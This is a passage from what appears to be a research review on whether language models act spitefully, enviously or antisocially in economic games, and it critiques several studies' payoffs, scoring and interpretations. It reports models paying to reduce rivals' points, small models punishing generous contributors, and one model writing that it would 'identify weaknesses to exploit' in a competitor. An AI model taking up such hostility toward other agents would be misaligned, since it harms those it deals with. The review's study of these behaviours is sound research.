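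So at least some refusals by older models can't have been attempts to hurt the other player. They may have reflected a preference for receivers who stand up for themselves, or what people in such stories usually do. They may also have reflected an assumption that the two players would meet again, in which case refusing a bad offer can be a sensible way to get a better one. Chan and colleagues found no significant difference between prompts describing a single encounter and prompts describing an endlessly repeated one. Running both the ordinary game and the impunity game on a current model would show how many refusals depend on the proposer losing money.

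A third approach gives the decision to an outsider. In *Outraged AI* (2025), models saw how one player had divided money with another and could pay to punish an unfair split. GPT-3.5, o3-mini and two DeepSeek models all punished more often than people did. Punishment jumped when the split went from 15:15 to 16:14, then rose little as the split became more unequal. An outsider acting purely from spite would punish a fair split just as readily, so the jump suggests that the models were enforcing a rule. This would help explain why a model might accept a poor offer for itself but still pay to punish unfairness towards someone else.

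People seem comfortable with a model enforcing such rules. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports a survey experiment in which participants did not consider it less appropriate for a model than for a human to reject an offer on someone's behalf.

None of these controls separates spite from envy, because a responder who accepts a low offer always ends up with less than the proposer. A money-burning game in which both players start with the same amount can separate the two motives.

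### Repeating a much-published game

The ultimatum game is so well known that a model may repeat what it has read about it. Aher and colleagues write that their models had almost certainly seen descriptions of the experiments the study replicated. They created new material for the other three experiments, but not for the ultimatum game.

Language models can reproduce the human pattern of rejecting low offers when asked to. In *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior* (2024), researchers had a language model demonstrate how a "human" responder would behave, then trained a simple artificial player on those demonstrations. The player rejected offers below 20% of the total, much as textbooks describe people doing. When the researchers asked for a "fair" responder instead, play settled at around an equal split.

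Some of the explanations that Cook and colleagues collected were about getting an offer accepted, which matters in an ultimatum game, but the models were playing a dictator game, in which a refusal would cost them nothing. Phi 4, a Microsoft model, justified giving away 40% by referring to research "where offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted". Gemma 3 defended a very low offer by writing, "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing". The models had apparently recognised something like the ultimatum game and recalled the reasoning that goes with it. Cook and colleagues also think the currency disguise worked partly because it stopped models from drawing on the academic literature.

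Araujo and Uhlig considered whether models just copy published responses, which they call "Parrot Mode", and concluded from the models' explanations that this plays little or no role. Those explanations are not very strong evidence, since they warn elsewhere that a model's explanation does not reliably show how it reached its answer. A better argument for their conclusion is that a model would not learn from any human experiment to give away nearly the whole pot.

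Copying is also difficult to rule out because the literature includes both experiments in which people reject low offers and the textbook solution, in which a responder accepts any positive amount. GPT-5 mini explained a 1% offer by reasoning that a rational responder should accept anything above zero, but it could have worked this out or recalled the standard solution. A model that refuses 2 out of 10 and one that accepts it could both be repeating something they have read. If so, we couldn't infer from either choice how the model would treat a rival in a game it didn't recognise.

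## Paying to lower another player's payoff without provocation

In a money-burning game, players can pay to destroy someone else's money even though nobody has made an unfair offer or broken a rule, so there is no offence to punish. Economists have run these games with people since the late 1990s. The results give a benchmark for language models and show how easy it is to mistake fear or envy for spite.

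### How often people burn money

Zizzo and Oswald put people in groups of four, seated behind screens, and had them win money by betting. Two of the four, picked by the alphabetical order of their surnames, got extra money to bet with and later a gift. Everyone could then pay to eliminate the others' winnings, at between 2 and 25 pence per pound depending on the session. In the main sessions, 62.5% of players did so, and players lost an average of 48.7% of their earnings.

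Much of this burning was probably not spite. The players started with unequal amounts and some received undeserved gifts, so the disadvantaged players may have acted out of envy. About nine in ten of the disadvantaged players who burned destroyed at least as much of the favoured players' money as of the other disadvantaged player's. Envy is a poor explanation for the favoured players who burned, but fear of being burned themselves is plausible. One of them wrote afterwards that the others were bound to "fry" a player with so much money, "So I fried them first".

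Raising the price of burning another player's money from 2 to 25 pence per pound should stop anyone with a spite weight between 0.02 and 0.25 from burning. Players burned smaller amounts at 25 pence, but the share who burned at all was unrelated to the price.

Joy-of-destruction games remove the unequal start. In the original version, by Abbink and Sadrieh, paired players could destroy each other's money for free over several rounds. Players chose destruction in 8.5% of decisions when victims could tell who was responsible, and in almost 40% when victims could not tell because a random device might have destroyed the money anyway.

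In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) reduced the game to a single round and charged players for destroying another player's money. According to *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of these experiments by Jeon and Mago (2026), players could pay 1 unit to destroy 5, and 25.8% did so when they could hide it, compared with 10% when they could not.

Even these figures include people who burned because they expected to be victims themselves. In the hidden version, 56.3% of burners expected this, compared with 85.7% in the open one. Roughly 11% of all players in the hidden version, and between 1% and 2% in the open one, burned without expecting to be victims.

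Letting only one player lower the other's payoff removes fear as a motive more cleanly. Jeon and Mago report destruction rates of 0%, 4%, 11% and 15.5% in four experiments of this kind. In the experiment with the 0% rate, 77.8% of players lowered the other's payoff when both could do so.

*Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite* (Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová, 2025) sorted 300 students by motive. Each student could burn half of a partner's 60 Czech crowns at no cost. First, both partners chose at the same time. Next, the students stated what they would do if a partner had burned and if a partner had not. Finally, they received only 30 crowns and could burn the money of a richer partner who had no decision to make. A spiteful person would burn every time, and a reciprocal person would burn only in response to burning. An inequality-averse person would burn in response to burning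 and would also burn the richer, inactive partner's money.

Only 1.7% of the students were spiteful by this test, while 6% were inequality-averse, 45% were reciprocal, and another 45% never burned. Because burning was free, even a tiny positive spite weight should have made someone burn every time. The low figure is therefore good evidence that few of these students had one. Staněk and colleagues also found no significant difference between hidden and open burning, although their sample gave them a 93% chance of detecting the difference that Abbink and Herrmann found.

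In the counting-task experiment by Niszczota and Grützner, 491 British adults chose how much to burn, and their targets could not retaliate. They burned at a similarly low rate, about 9.65% of the maximum on average, against strangers who had done the counting without a language model. The median was zero, so a minority did all of this burning. The average rose to 36% against strangers who had relied on a model for all five tasks. Each participant made 13 decisions in a row about different strangers, which may have encouraged them to treat the strangers differently.

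People might behave differently if, like language models, they had no real money at stake. Jeon and Mago cite an experiment that compared real with hypothetical payments. People destroyed slightly less when the money was real, but they responded to prices and to inequality in the same way in both cases.

### A substitute for the missing experiment

No published study appears to have tested whether language models will pay to destroy another player's money in a money-burning game. In a common-pot game that Teo ran, some models paid to reduce the earnings of generous contributors in the first round, before any punishment had occurred. This comes close to unprovoked harm, but the models were responding to what the others had contributed.

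The best available substitute is the point-allocation game in *neuralFOMO*, Ramamoorthy and colleagues' study of envy. They tested eight models, all since superseded: GPT-5 mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3.2, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a version of Qwen 3. Each model chose among four options, each of which added or subtracted points for the model itself and for another of the eight, identified by name.

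Each conversation had three turns. The model first chose an option without information about how the peer was doing. Ramamoorthy and colleagues then told it that the peer was ahead or behind, by a marginal or a significant amount, and asked whether it wanted to switch. Finally, they told it which option the peer had supposedly chosen and again offered a switch. The peer never played. The researchers ran all 16 combinations of the four status messages and four possible peer choices for each of 56 pairings, making 896 conversations for each set of payoffs, or 112 per model.

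The paper uses three sets of payoffs, which it calls matrices. The table gives each option as (own points, peer's points). Its last three rows show the spite weight that a player would need, under the linear formula, to prefer each option to the one above it.

| | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | (5, 7) | (5, 7) | (5, 9) |
| Option B | (4, 2) | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Option C | (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (1, −2) |
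| Option D | (−3, −5) | (−1, −6) | (−3, −4) |
| B over A | s above 0.2 | s above 0.17 | s above 0.125 |
| C over B | s above 1 | s above 0.67 | s above 1 |
| D over C | s above 1 | s above 0.75 | s above 2 |

A purely selfish player takes A every time. Each step down the table gives both the model and the peer fewer points, so the choices resemble burning, with the model giving up a different amount under each option. But here the model starts behind the peer under option A, rather than equal to it.

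### Giving up one point to take five

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B in M1 on every turn, against every peer. Choosing B instead of A gave them 1 point less and the peer 5 points less, the same ratio as in the money-burning example where players start with 10 each. This choice is consistent with a spite weight above 0.2.

Choosing B also fits envy. Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, A is worth 5 − 2α because the model is 2 points behind, and B is worth 4 − 2β because it is 2 points ahead. B is better when α exceeds β by more than 0.5. A model that disliked inequality would therefore also choose B if it disliked being behind considerably more than being ahead.

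The status messages could help to separate spite from envy if the model cares about its overall score and not just the points in the matrix. If such a model believes it is already well ahead, it loses 1 point and adds 4 to its lead by choosing B over A, which no player with a β of zero or more would want. Claude and DeepSeek still chose B when told that the peer was behind, so if they cared about their overall scores, their choices fit spite better than envy. But a model that settled on B in the first turn and ignored the later messages would have made the same choices.

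Their explanations are not very hostile. Both models defended B as ethical because both players gain points. This defence is weak, since both players also gain under A, where they gain 12 points in total instead of 6. Claude also said that B gave it a modest lead, which it thought reasonable "in a competitive evaluation". It had good grounds for seeing the task that way, because the prompt described research that was scoring language models out of 100 on speed, reasoning and other factors, and the model could choose its own points for one of these factors. A model could easily infer that it was supposed to score higher than its peers, in which case B would be a sensible move and not evidence of spite.

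This choice would be much more informative if option A gave each side 5 points. By choosing B, the model would then lose 1 point and its peer would lose 3. Because the two would be equal under A, this would rule out envy, as in the money-burning game with equal starts, and a spiteful player would choose B whenever s was above 1/3. The prompt would also need to make earning points for itself the model's stated goal.

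### Paying to widen a lead

M2 is a better test of spite because B already puts the model 3 points ahead. Moving from B to C lowers the model's payoff by 2 points and the peer's by 3, which widens the lead to 4. Moving from C to D lowers the model's payoff by 3 and the peer's by 4, which widens the lead to 5. Based only on the points in the matrix, envy can't explain either move because the model isn't behind. Linear spite can explain C if s is above 2/3 and D if s is above 3/4. A player who maximises relative payoff chooses D.

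Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe Llama 4 Maverick as starting with B in M2, switching to C when it was behind, and ending with D, which left it with −1 and the peer with −6. If this description is accurate, the choice of D is the clearest example of spite by a language model in this literature.

However, the order of these choices weakens the case. Llama took C only after learning that the peer was ahead in the wider evaluation. If it counted that deficit, choosing C meant giving up 2 points to get 1 point closer to the peer, which suits an envious player with α above 2. Choosing D meant giving up 3 more to get another point closer, which requires α above 3. Envy this strong is unusual, but Cook and colleagues used dictator games to estimate an α of about 3.3 for Llama 4 Maverick, with very little guilt. A player with those parameters would choose B in M2 at first and D once it believed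 it was far behind, much as Llama did.

Only the first two turns test unprovoked harm. By the last turn, the model has seen the peer's supposed choice, and if that choice took points away, harming the peer in return is retaliation. Ramamoorthy and colleagues describe Llama's switches as a typical pattern but don't report how often it made them.

Llama's choices in M1 are even harder to explain by a fixed attitude, because no single spite weight fits them all. It began with C, which requires a spite weight above 1, since B offers the same lead and 3 more points. When it was behind, it switched to A, which gives the peer the most points and is the best choice only for a player with a weight below 0.2. It later settled on B. The envy estimate that fitted M2 so well predicts B throughout.

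Other models also chose C in M1 at times. GPT-5 mini switched to it when behind, apparently to reduce the peer's score, although it had explained in one conversation that B gave the same advantage while giving up fewer points. Qwen moved from A to C after an aggressive choice by the peer, giving up 4 points to take 8 from the peer. Ramamoorthy and colleagues call this "spite-driven decision-making". Qwen's stated aim was a more balanced score, but B would have left the same gap and given both sides 3 more points. The choice reflects either a strong preference for hurting the peer or a misreading of the options. A payoff check like the one Ross and colleagues used could show which is more likely.

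Mistral Small behaved quite differently from Llama, choosing B in M1 and M2 whatever messages it received. Its stated reason was that this was fair to both sides. Ramamoorthy and colleagues treat it as the most cooperative of the eight models.

B is a strange choice for a cooperative player, though. In M2, choosing B over A lowers the peer's payoff by 6 points to keep the model from being 2 points behind, and it leaves a wider gap between them than A does. Mistral showed restraint by never choosing C or D, but so did Claude and DeepSeek. Yet the paper calls Mistral "cooperative" for choosing B and calls the other two "rigid competitors" for the same choice. The labels seem to depend more on the models' explanations than on their choices.

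### Errors in the scoring and the descriptions

The paper describes M2 as a set of options in which earning more points also gives the model a bigger lead, so selfish and competitive motives favor the same choice. In the printed payoffs, however, the model's own points fall from 5 to −1 as its position improves from 2 points behind to 5 ahead. The paper's description of M3, in which gaining points means giving up some of a lead, fits M2 much better. In M3, B and C give the same lead and D gives a smaller one, so even a player who cares only about relative payoff has no reason to choose C or D over B.

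On the printed payoffs, D gives Llama the largest lead available in M2. A reader who relied on the descriptions would instead think that D lowers both Llama's points and its lead, so Llama's choice of D would look like a plain mistake.

One example in the text doesn't match the payoffs either. Ramamoorthy and colleagues praise GPT-5 mini for noticing that, in M2, choosing B against a peer who had chosen A would produce a tie at nine points each. If the points from both choices are added together, the result in M2 is either 11 to 6 or 9 to 8, depending on which player receives the 5 points from the peer's option A. The tie would occur in M1 if GPT-5 mini receives the 5 points. The example may come from the wrong matrix, or the model may have made an error that the paper presents as advanced reasoning.

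The three scores that summarise the choices have problems of their own. All of them compare the chosen option with the range of options available:

- "Self-first" is supposed to measure how much the model prioritises its own points. The formula divides the points the model gave up by the most it could have given up, so a perfectly selfish model scores 0 and a model that chooses D scores 1.
- "Gap-focus" measures the size of the model's lead compared with the largest lead on offer.
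- "Peer-reduce" measures how many of the peer's available points the model removed.

The first score is higher when a model gives up a larger share of the points it could have had, so the paper's statements about self-interest need to be reversed. The paper reports that Llama had some of the highest self-interest scores in M1, which means that Llama sacrificed more of its own points than most other models. It also reports that self-interest rose steadily from M1 to M3, which means that models gave up a larger share of their possible points over time.

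The scores also change when a model's choices stay the same. Using the printed formula, a model that always chooses B has a gap-focus score of 1 in M1, 0.8 in M2 and 1 in M3. Its peer-reduce score rises from 0.42 to 0.46 to 0.62. Ramamoorthy and colleagues report the same two trends across the models as a whole, and interpret the rise in peer-reduce scores as a sign that competition intensified. The payoffs could have produced both trends without any model becoming more competitive.

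They make this mistake in concluding that Claude and DeepSeek cared less about relative gains when the payoffs grew. The two models' gap-focus scores fell from 1 in M1 to about 0.6 in M2, but both models chose B in both games, and the scores fell only because the largest available lead had risen from 2 to 5. The reported 0.6 is 3 divided by 5, which is not what the printed formula gives, so the calculation may have skipped a step that the paper describes.

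Mistral's scores are also puzzling. If it always chose B in M1, its scores should be identical to Claude's and DeepSeek's, including the maximum for gap-focus, but the paper reports that it had the lowest envy scores on every measure. Either Mistral sometimes chose something else, or there is an error in the scores.

Most of the results appear as heat maps, with one coloured cell for each pairing of models and no error estimates. The paper also acknowledges that the randomness settings were not the same for all models. It is therefore hard to tell whether a small difference between two models, or between one model's treatment of two peers, is more than chance. A table of how often each model chose each option on each turn would be much more useful, because readers could calculate the thresholds themselves.

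### What the models reported about envy

*neuralFOMO* gave models four envy questionnaires. The first distinguishes benign envy, which makes people try harder, from malicious envy, which makes them want to bring the other person down. In the second, models reported how strongly they reacted when peers outperformed them. The third covered envy at work, and in the fourth, models imagined a sibling and rated which of the two was more supportive, stubborn and so on. Separately, models role-played seven workplace scenes in which a peer took credit for their work, became their boss and cut their pay.

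The models' ratings in the workplace scenes don't match their choices in the points game very well. Llama 4 Maverick was the most destructive player in the game but the most collaborative model in the workplace scenes. Grok 3 mini had one of the higher workplace envy ratings, slightly below Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, yet it justified its choices in the game by its own gains, and Ramamoorthy and colleagues class it as non-envious. Mistral Small, supposedly a cooperator, rated its reactions to more successful peers between 4.73 and 6.36 on a seven-point scale.

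The questionnaires also gave conflicting results. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave itself the most modest ratings in the sibling exercise, but when GPT-5 mini outperformed it on intellectual tasks, it wrote that it would study GPT-5 mini's architecture and "identify weaknesses to exploit". This response was hostile, but the model could not act on it and gave up nothing by writing it.

The workplace instructions explain some of the envy. They described a competitive environment, told the models to acknowledge negative emotions and not to "dismiss or deny the experience", and asked for a rating of envy or jealousy. A model that reported none would have come close to breaking these instructions. Nearly all the models reported less envy once the scenes offered them recognition or leadership, as any reader of the story would expect. The drop more likely reflects this change in the story than models learning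 from experience and maturing, which Ramamoorthy and colleagues suggest as a possible explanation.

The paper compares the models' answers to the workplace questionnaire with those of human workers. It reports that Llama came closest to people in its sensitivity to threats, based on a correlation of −0.68. But a negative correlation means that Llama's pattern ran opposite to the human one, according to a note under the paper's results table. This result therefore can't support the description of Llama as envious.

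Where the two kinds of evidence conflict, the choices deserve more weight. A model that picks C or D gives up points it could have kept, but it loses none by reporting high envy, and may be following the prompt when it does. The questionnaires are more useful as a reason for caution about the explanations models give for their choices, since models write fluently about resentment or fairness in both settings. Claude and Mistral took the same number of points from the peer with the same option, but one described it partly as a competitive edge and the other as a fair deal.

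## Paying to punish, and the effect of reasoning

A player who pays to punish others may be enforcing a rule, taking revenge or acting out of spite, and the choice of target is a clue to which. Economists usually study this in a public goods game with a punishment stage. Players put money into a common pot, share the proceeds equally and can then pay to reduce one another's earnings.

### Free riders and contributors

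In a common version of the game, four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Every token put in the pot returns 0.4 to each player, so the group gets 1.6 but the contributor loses 0.6. If all four contribute everything, each earns 32. If one player contributes nothing while the others contribute everything, the free rider earns 44 and the others earn 24 each. The players then see what everyone contributed and can pay 1 token to remove 3 from another player.

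Five tokens spent on punishment take 15 from the free rider, more than the 12 they gained by not contributing. If the free rider then contributes fully in the next round, each of the other players earns 8 more, so a player who paid for all the punishment alone would be 3 tokens better off after one round. Punishing a free rider can therefore help both the group and the punisher, except in the last round, when it comes too late to change anyone's behaviour.

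Punishing a contributor has the opposite effect. If someone who gave 20 tokens reacts by giving nothing, each of the other players, including the punisher, loses 8 tokens a round.

Envy can't easily explain punishing contributors either. Before any punishment, a player who contributes more earns less in that round than one who contributes less, so an envious player has no reason to punish someone who contributed more, unless that person is ahead from earlier rounds.

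A spiteful player with a weight above 1/3 would pay 1 to remove 3 from anybody. Spite alone would lead this player to punish high and low contributors alike, because each token of punishment does the same damage to whoever receives it. If a player punishes contributors more than free riders, something else must be involved, such as revenge, resentment of generous people or a misunderstanding of the rules.

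### Antisocial punishment among people

In *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) report public goods experiments with 16 comparable groups of participants around the world. People in some places punished only low contributors, while people in others punished high contributors just as much. This antisocial punishment sometimes cancelled the gain in cooperation that punishment otherwise brings. The researchers found more of it in countries with weak norms of civic cooperation and a weak rule of law.

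*Understanding and Addressing Cultural Variation in Costly Antisocial Punishment* reports that university students in Boston, Melbourne, Chengdu and Zurich quickly learned to benefit from contributing together. In Muscat, Istanbul, Minsk and Athens, a substantial share of students paid to punish people who were more generous than they were.

Players acting out of plain spite would punish high and low contributors equally, and *Explaining Antisocial Punishment* notes that such results led some researchers to consider a human tendency towards spite and "hyper-competitiveness". But revenge could produce the same pattern, because free riders who lose money to punishment may retaliate against the contributors, who are the most likely to have punished them.

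*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (Henrich, McElreath and colleagues, 2006) used two other games, an ultimatum game and one in which an outsider could punish, with 1,762 adults from 15 populations. People in several populations were willing to punish excessive generosity. Antisocial punishment by a language model would therefore resemble human behaviour, and the model could have learned it from descriptions of people.

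### Models that reason before they answer

Li and Shirado provide the most direct evidence on how reasoning affects punishment. They tested ten models, one ordinary model and one reasoning model from each of five families. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B, the pair was the same model with its reasoning mode on or off. Each model played each of six games 100 times.

Three of the games measure willingness to help: a dictator game, a prisoner's dilemma and a one-round public goods game. The other three measure willingness to punish. One of these is an ultimatum game, in which a player punishes by refusing an offer.

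In the second-party punishment game, the model and its partner each start with 100 points. According to the prompt, the model gave its partner 50 points, which were doubled in the transfer, and the partner gave nothing. The partner now has 200 points and the model has 50. The model can either remove 30 points from the partner, giving up 1 of its own points for every 5 removed, or do nothing.

In the third-party punishment game, one player gains 30 points by taking from another, who loses 50. The model, as the observer, then has the same option to remove 30 points from the taker.

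| Models compared (without → with reasoning) | Share given in dictator game | Contributed to common pot | Punished own partner | Punished as outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50% → 42% | 96% → 20% | 13% → 4% | 98% → 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash-Thinking | 47% → 30% | 100% → 2% | 100% → 74% | 100% → 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 49% → 28% | 23% → 0% | 90% → 79% | 95% → 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 41% → 32% | 99% → 93% | 92% → 74% | 97% → 100% |
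| Qwen3-30B → with extended thinking | 50% → 10% | 64% → 0% | 96% → 57% | 100% → 59% |

In every model family, the reasoning model gave less and was less likely to punish its own partner, which suggests indifference to other players more than spite.

This conclusion is less certain for third-party punishment, which fell with reasoning in three model families but rose slightly in DeepSeek and Claude. The rises were small partly because the models in those two families already punished at least 95% of the time without reasoning. Both families also demanded more in the ultimatum game when they reasoned.

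The low rates of punishment are better evidence about spite than the high ones. As in the earlier money-burning example, a player gives up 1 point to take 5 from its partner, so a player with a spite weight above 0.2 or an envy parameter above 0.25 should punish every time. GPT-4o punished its partner in only 13% of trials and o1 in only 4%, even though the partner had behaved badly and was 150 points ahead. A model with a strong wish to hurt others should have punished more often.

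GPT-4o's choices also don't fit a fixed spite weight. Punishing costs the same and does the same damage in both punishment games, but GPT-4o punished 98% of the time when it was an outsider. It seems to have been enforcing a rule on someone else's behalf.

DeepSeek-R1 was willing to punish others for being ungenerous, even though it was often ungenerous itself. It never contributed to the common pot, yet it punished its partner in 79% of trials and the taker in all of them. These choices look more hostile, but it also gave away more than a quarter of its points in the dictator game, where a spiteful player would give nothing.

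High punishment rates are hard to interpret because the target had always done something wrong and was always ahead of the model. A model could have punished out of spite, envy or a sense of fairness. Giving models the same option to punish a partner who had given 50 points would separate these motives much better. The prompts also left unclear whether the players would meet again, so punishment could have been an attempt to get better treatment later.

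The order of the options may also have affected the results. In Li and Shirado's prompts, "Option A" meant cooperating in the cooperation games and punishing in the second-party and third-party punishment games. A model that favoured the first option would have seemed both generous and punitive, and if reasoning weakened that tendency, rates of cooperation and punishment would both fall. Option order can't explain all the results, since GPT-4o usually chose A in the public goods game but B when it could punish its partner. Li and Shirado acknowledge that future work should randomise the order.

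Another test of reasoning changed the prompt for a single model, GPT-4o. It contributed in 96% of public goods trials when it answered directly, but in only 33% when the prompt required 15 reasoning steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer reduced contributions by 58%. In one five-step example, the last step was about uncertainty and maximising self-interest, a goal the prompt had not set. Reasoning may therefore change behaviour partly by leading the model to decide what the task is about.

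Li and Shirado suggest that reasoning models may have learned a competitive outlook because developers often train and test them on tasks in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The punishment results don't fit this explanation very well. A player who cared about finishing ahead would give up 6 points to take 30 from a partner, but reasoning made models less likely to do so.

A reasoning model can do a lot of harm without being hostile. In a ten-round public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o players averaged 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 players averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 tended to earn more than GPT-4o in the early rounds by keeping its points while GPT-4o contributed.

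### When models can reward as well as punish

In those punishment games, a model could only punish or do nothing. *Corrupted by Reasoning* also let models reward one another. Seven players played a public goods game for 15 rounds, and in each round they chose between a group that allowed punishments and rewards and one that did not. Players in the first group received 20 extra tokens to keep or spend. Each token spent either gave another player 1 token or took 3 from that player.

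All nine models or model settings chose rewards more often than punishments. The number of punishments per reward ranged from 0 for GPT-4o to 0.88 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 1.66 in an earlier experiment with people. This is good evidence against general spite. A spiteful player would never pay to reward anyone, and neither would a player who wanted to finish ahead, because each reward lowers their relative payoff by 2 tokens.

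The prompts set no goal, but the sample history in them included the player's rank, which hinted at competition. The models still mostly used their tokens to help others.

The effect of reasoning is less clear here. The reasoning models contributed less on average, between 5.4 and 12.6 tokens out of 20, against 13.7 to 18.7 for the ordinary models. Most of them also had a higher ratio of punishments to rewards than most of the ordinary models, which seems to conflict with Li and Shirado's results. But this ratio can rise because a model gives fewer rewards, even if it punishes no more. Two of the five reasoning settings also had only one run. To connect these results to spite, we would need to know how often each model punished and whether it punished free riders or contributors.

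Some punishment may also be meant to impress observers. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) used model-based agents to simulate people who could punish someone for being selfish. When others could see the decision, 64.8% punished, compared with 48.9% when it was private. Concern for reputation would explain the difference, whereas a spiteful agent would have no reason to punish more in public. In the original joy-of-destruction game, by contrast, people destroyed more when they could hide it. The private punishment could still have several motives. The agents were also imitating people, so their choices are weak evidence of how a model would act for itself.

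### Small models that punished contributors

Teo's appendix on punishment is the main evidence of antisocial punishment by language models. Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The game followed the four-player version that Herrmann and colleagues used. After each round, a model could assign up to 10 punishment points to each of the other players. Each point cost the model 1 token and took 3 tokens from the player it punished.

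Teo measured the slope of the punishment a player received against that player's contribution. The slope is positive if higher contributors received more punishment and negative if lower contributors did. The table also shows whether players punished more after being punished, and how the punishment stage changed contributions in the final round.

| Model size | Slope, all rounds | Slope, first round | Correlation with punishment received earlier | Change in final contribution, tokens |
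|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 | −0.25 |
| 1.5B | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 | −2.20 |
| 3B | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 | −2.32 |
| 7B | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 | −1.97 |
| 14B | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 | −2.18 |
| 32B | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 | −0.51 |

Over all rounds, the 1.5B, 7B and 14B models punished high contributors more than low contributors, while the 32B model did the opposite. There is no steady trend with size. The punishment stage slightly lowered final contributions at every size, whereas it raised them by about 12 tokens in the human experiments that Teo cites.

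Which players the models punished doesn't explain this drop very well. Contributions dropped most with the 3B model, although it punished high and low contributors about equally.

Teo argues that the antisocial pattern is a reflex, because it appears in the first round, before anyone has received punishment. The 1.5B and 14B models do show the pattern in the first round. For the 7B model, however, the slope is −0.54 in the first round and +0.54 over all rounds. Either this model changed its targets during the game or one of the signs is wrong.

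Teo also treats the low correlations with earlier punishment as evidence that the models were not retaliating. This would be an important difference from people, whose antisocial punishment can be retaliatory. But the printed punishment prompt doesn't tell a model how much punishment it has received or who assigned it, and the models could hardly retaliate without that information.

The prompt also omits an even more basic fact, that the pot benefits everyone. It lists what each player "put in the pot" and explains the price of punishment. The prompts for choosing a contribution do explain that the pot benefits everyone. If the models saw only the printed text when they decided whom to punish, they may not have known that a large contribution was generous. A small model might also have assigned larger punishments to players with larger numbers beside their names. Until someone repeats the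 experiment with the full rules in the prompt, the positive slopes are weak evidence of hostility towards generous players.

Teo ran four versions that called the same sanction a "deduction", a "fee", "points" or a "punishment". No label consistently raised or lowered contributions, and Teo concludes that the cost of the sanction, not its name, reduced cooperation. The figures don't support this very well, because the label also seems to matter, though not in a predictable way. At 14B, final contributions ranged from 5.92 tokens with "points" to 10.70 with "punishment", a bigger difference than adding the punishment stage made at any model size. At 7B, final contributions were higher in the "fee" version than in the game without punishment.

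The study is a single-author working draft, and Teo describes the choice of targets as a secondary finding that needs replication. The slopes changed considerably with wording and model size. When the software could not read a model's answer, it recorded zero punishment, so the true amount may be higher. Teo expects this to have little effect on the slopes, but false zeros would tend to make a real preference for certain targets look weaker.

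### Do newer models converge on self-interest?

In Affonso's comparison of 25 models in 38 games, newer and more capable models did not consistently cooperate less, which is evidence against the idea that better reasoning makes models more selfish. Average cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's smaller models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3.

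Reasoning modes had little effect on cooperation in this study. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without reasoning and 39.3% with it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 28.5% to 26.5%. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3. These results may differ from Li and Shirado's because most of Affonso's games lasted ten rounds, and the models had this information. Reasoning ahead in such a game may show that cooperating now can bring cooperation later.

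The final round is a better test of motive because cooperating can't bring a later reward. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in that round, which is the opposite of spite because the model gives up some of its own payoff to raise another player's. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54.1% of the time in the ninth round and never in the tenth, as a self-interested player would. These figures are less precise than those for the smaller models because Affonso had the most capable models play each game only once against each opponent.

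Many models also stopped cooperating after the other player defected. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after the other player cooperated and 4.5% after the other player defected, and Gemini 3 Flash almost never cooperated after a defection. Defecting also earns more in that round, so this isn't costly punishment.

Llama 3.3 70B had the strangest pattern, cooperating 14.3% of the time after cooperation and 22.2% after defection. Like an antisocial punisher, it treated cooperative players worse, but again it gave up no immediate payoff to do so.

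Affonso's games included third-party punishment, in which an observer can pay to reduce the payoff of someone who has divided money. The paper doesn't report separate results for it, but the full data are public and could show whether models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 punish only unfair divisions or fair ones too.

There is little other evidence from 2026 on whom newer models pay to punish. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) includes a simulated market in which agents can pay to punish defectors or leave the cost to others. This setup tests whether agents will enforce a rule, but not whether they will hurt cooperative players.

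*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies competing agents that could report one another's violations. The agents filed few reports, although some sent hostile messages. Agents that wanted to hurt their rivals would have had a reason to report them often, unless they expected reporting to harm them too. The hostile messages are weak evidence of spite, since sending them did not reduce the sender's payoff.

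A clearer test could build on the prompt in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), which describes a ten-round public goods game with punishment and tells each player that its "sole objective" is to maximise its own score. A player with that goal would be making a mistake if it paid to punish anyone in the last round. If a model understood the rules and still paid in that round to punish high and low contributors alike, neither its instructions nor the hope of later gain would explain the choice.

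## How describing a game as a competition changes choices

Researchers use four methods to make a game more competitive without changing its payoffs. They can relabel the game as a contest or the other player as a rival. They can assign the model a goal, such as earning the most or beating the others. They can also tell the model where it ranks, or give it a character to play, such as a ruthless trader.

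Of these changes, only a new label leaves the task the same. A goal changes which choice is correct, for example when a prompt tells a model to finish ahead in the money-burning game. Models that run simulated firms are also given a goal. Information about rank changes who the model thinks is ahead. In the earlier example, an envious player burned money when starting from (10, 14) but not from (10, 10), so a model that becomes destructive when it learns it is behind, as some did in *neuralFOMO*, may have been envious all along. An assigned character gives the model someone else's attitude to adopt, so the experiment mainly tests how well the model can imitate that character.

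### The Wall Street Game

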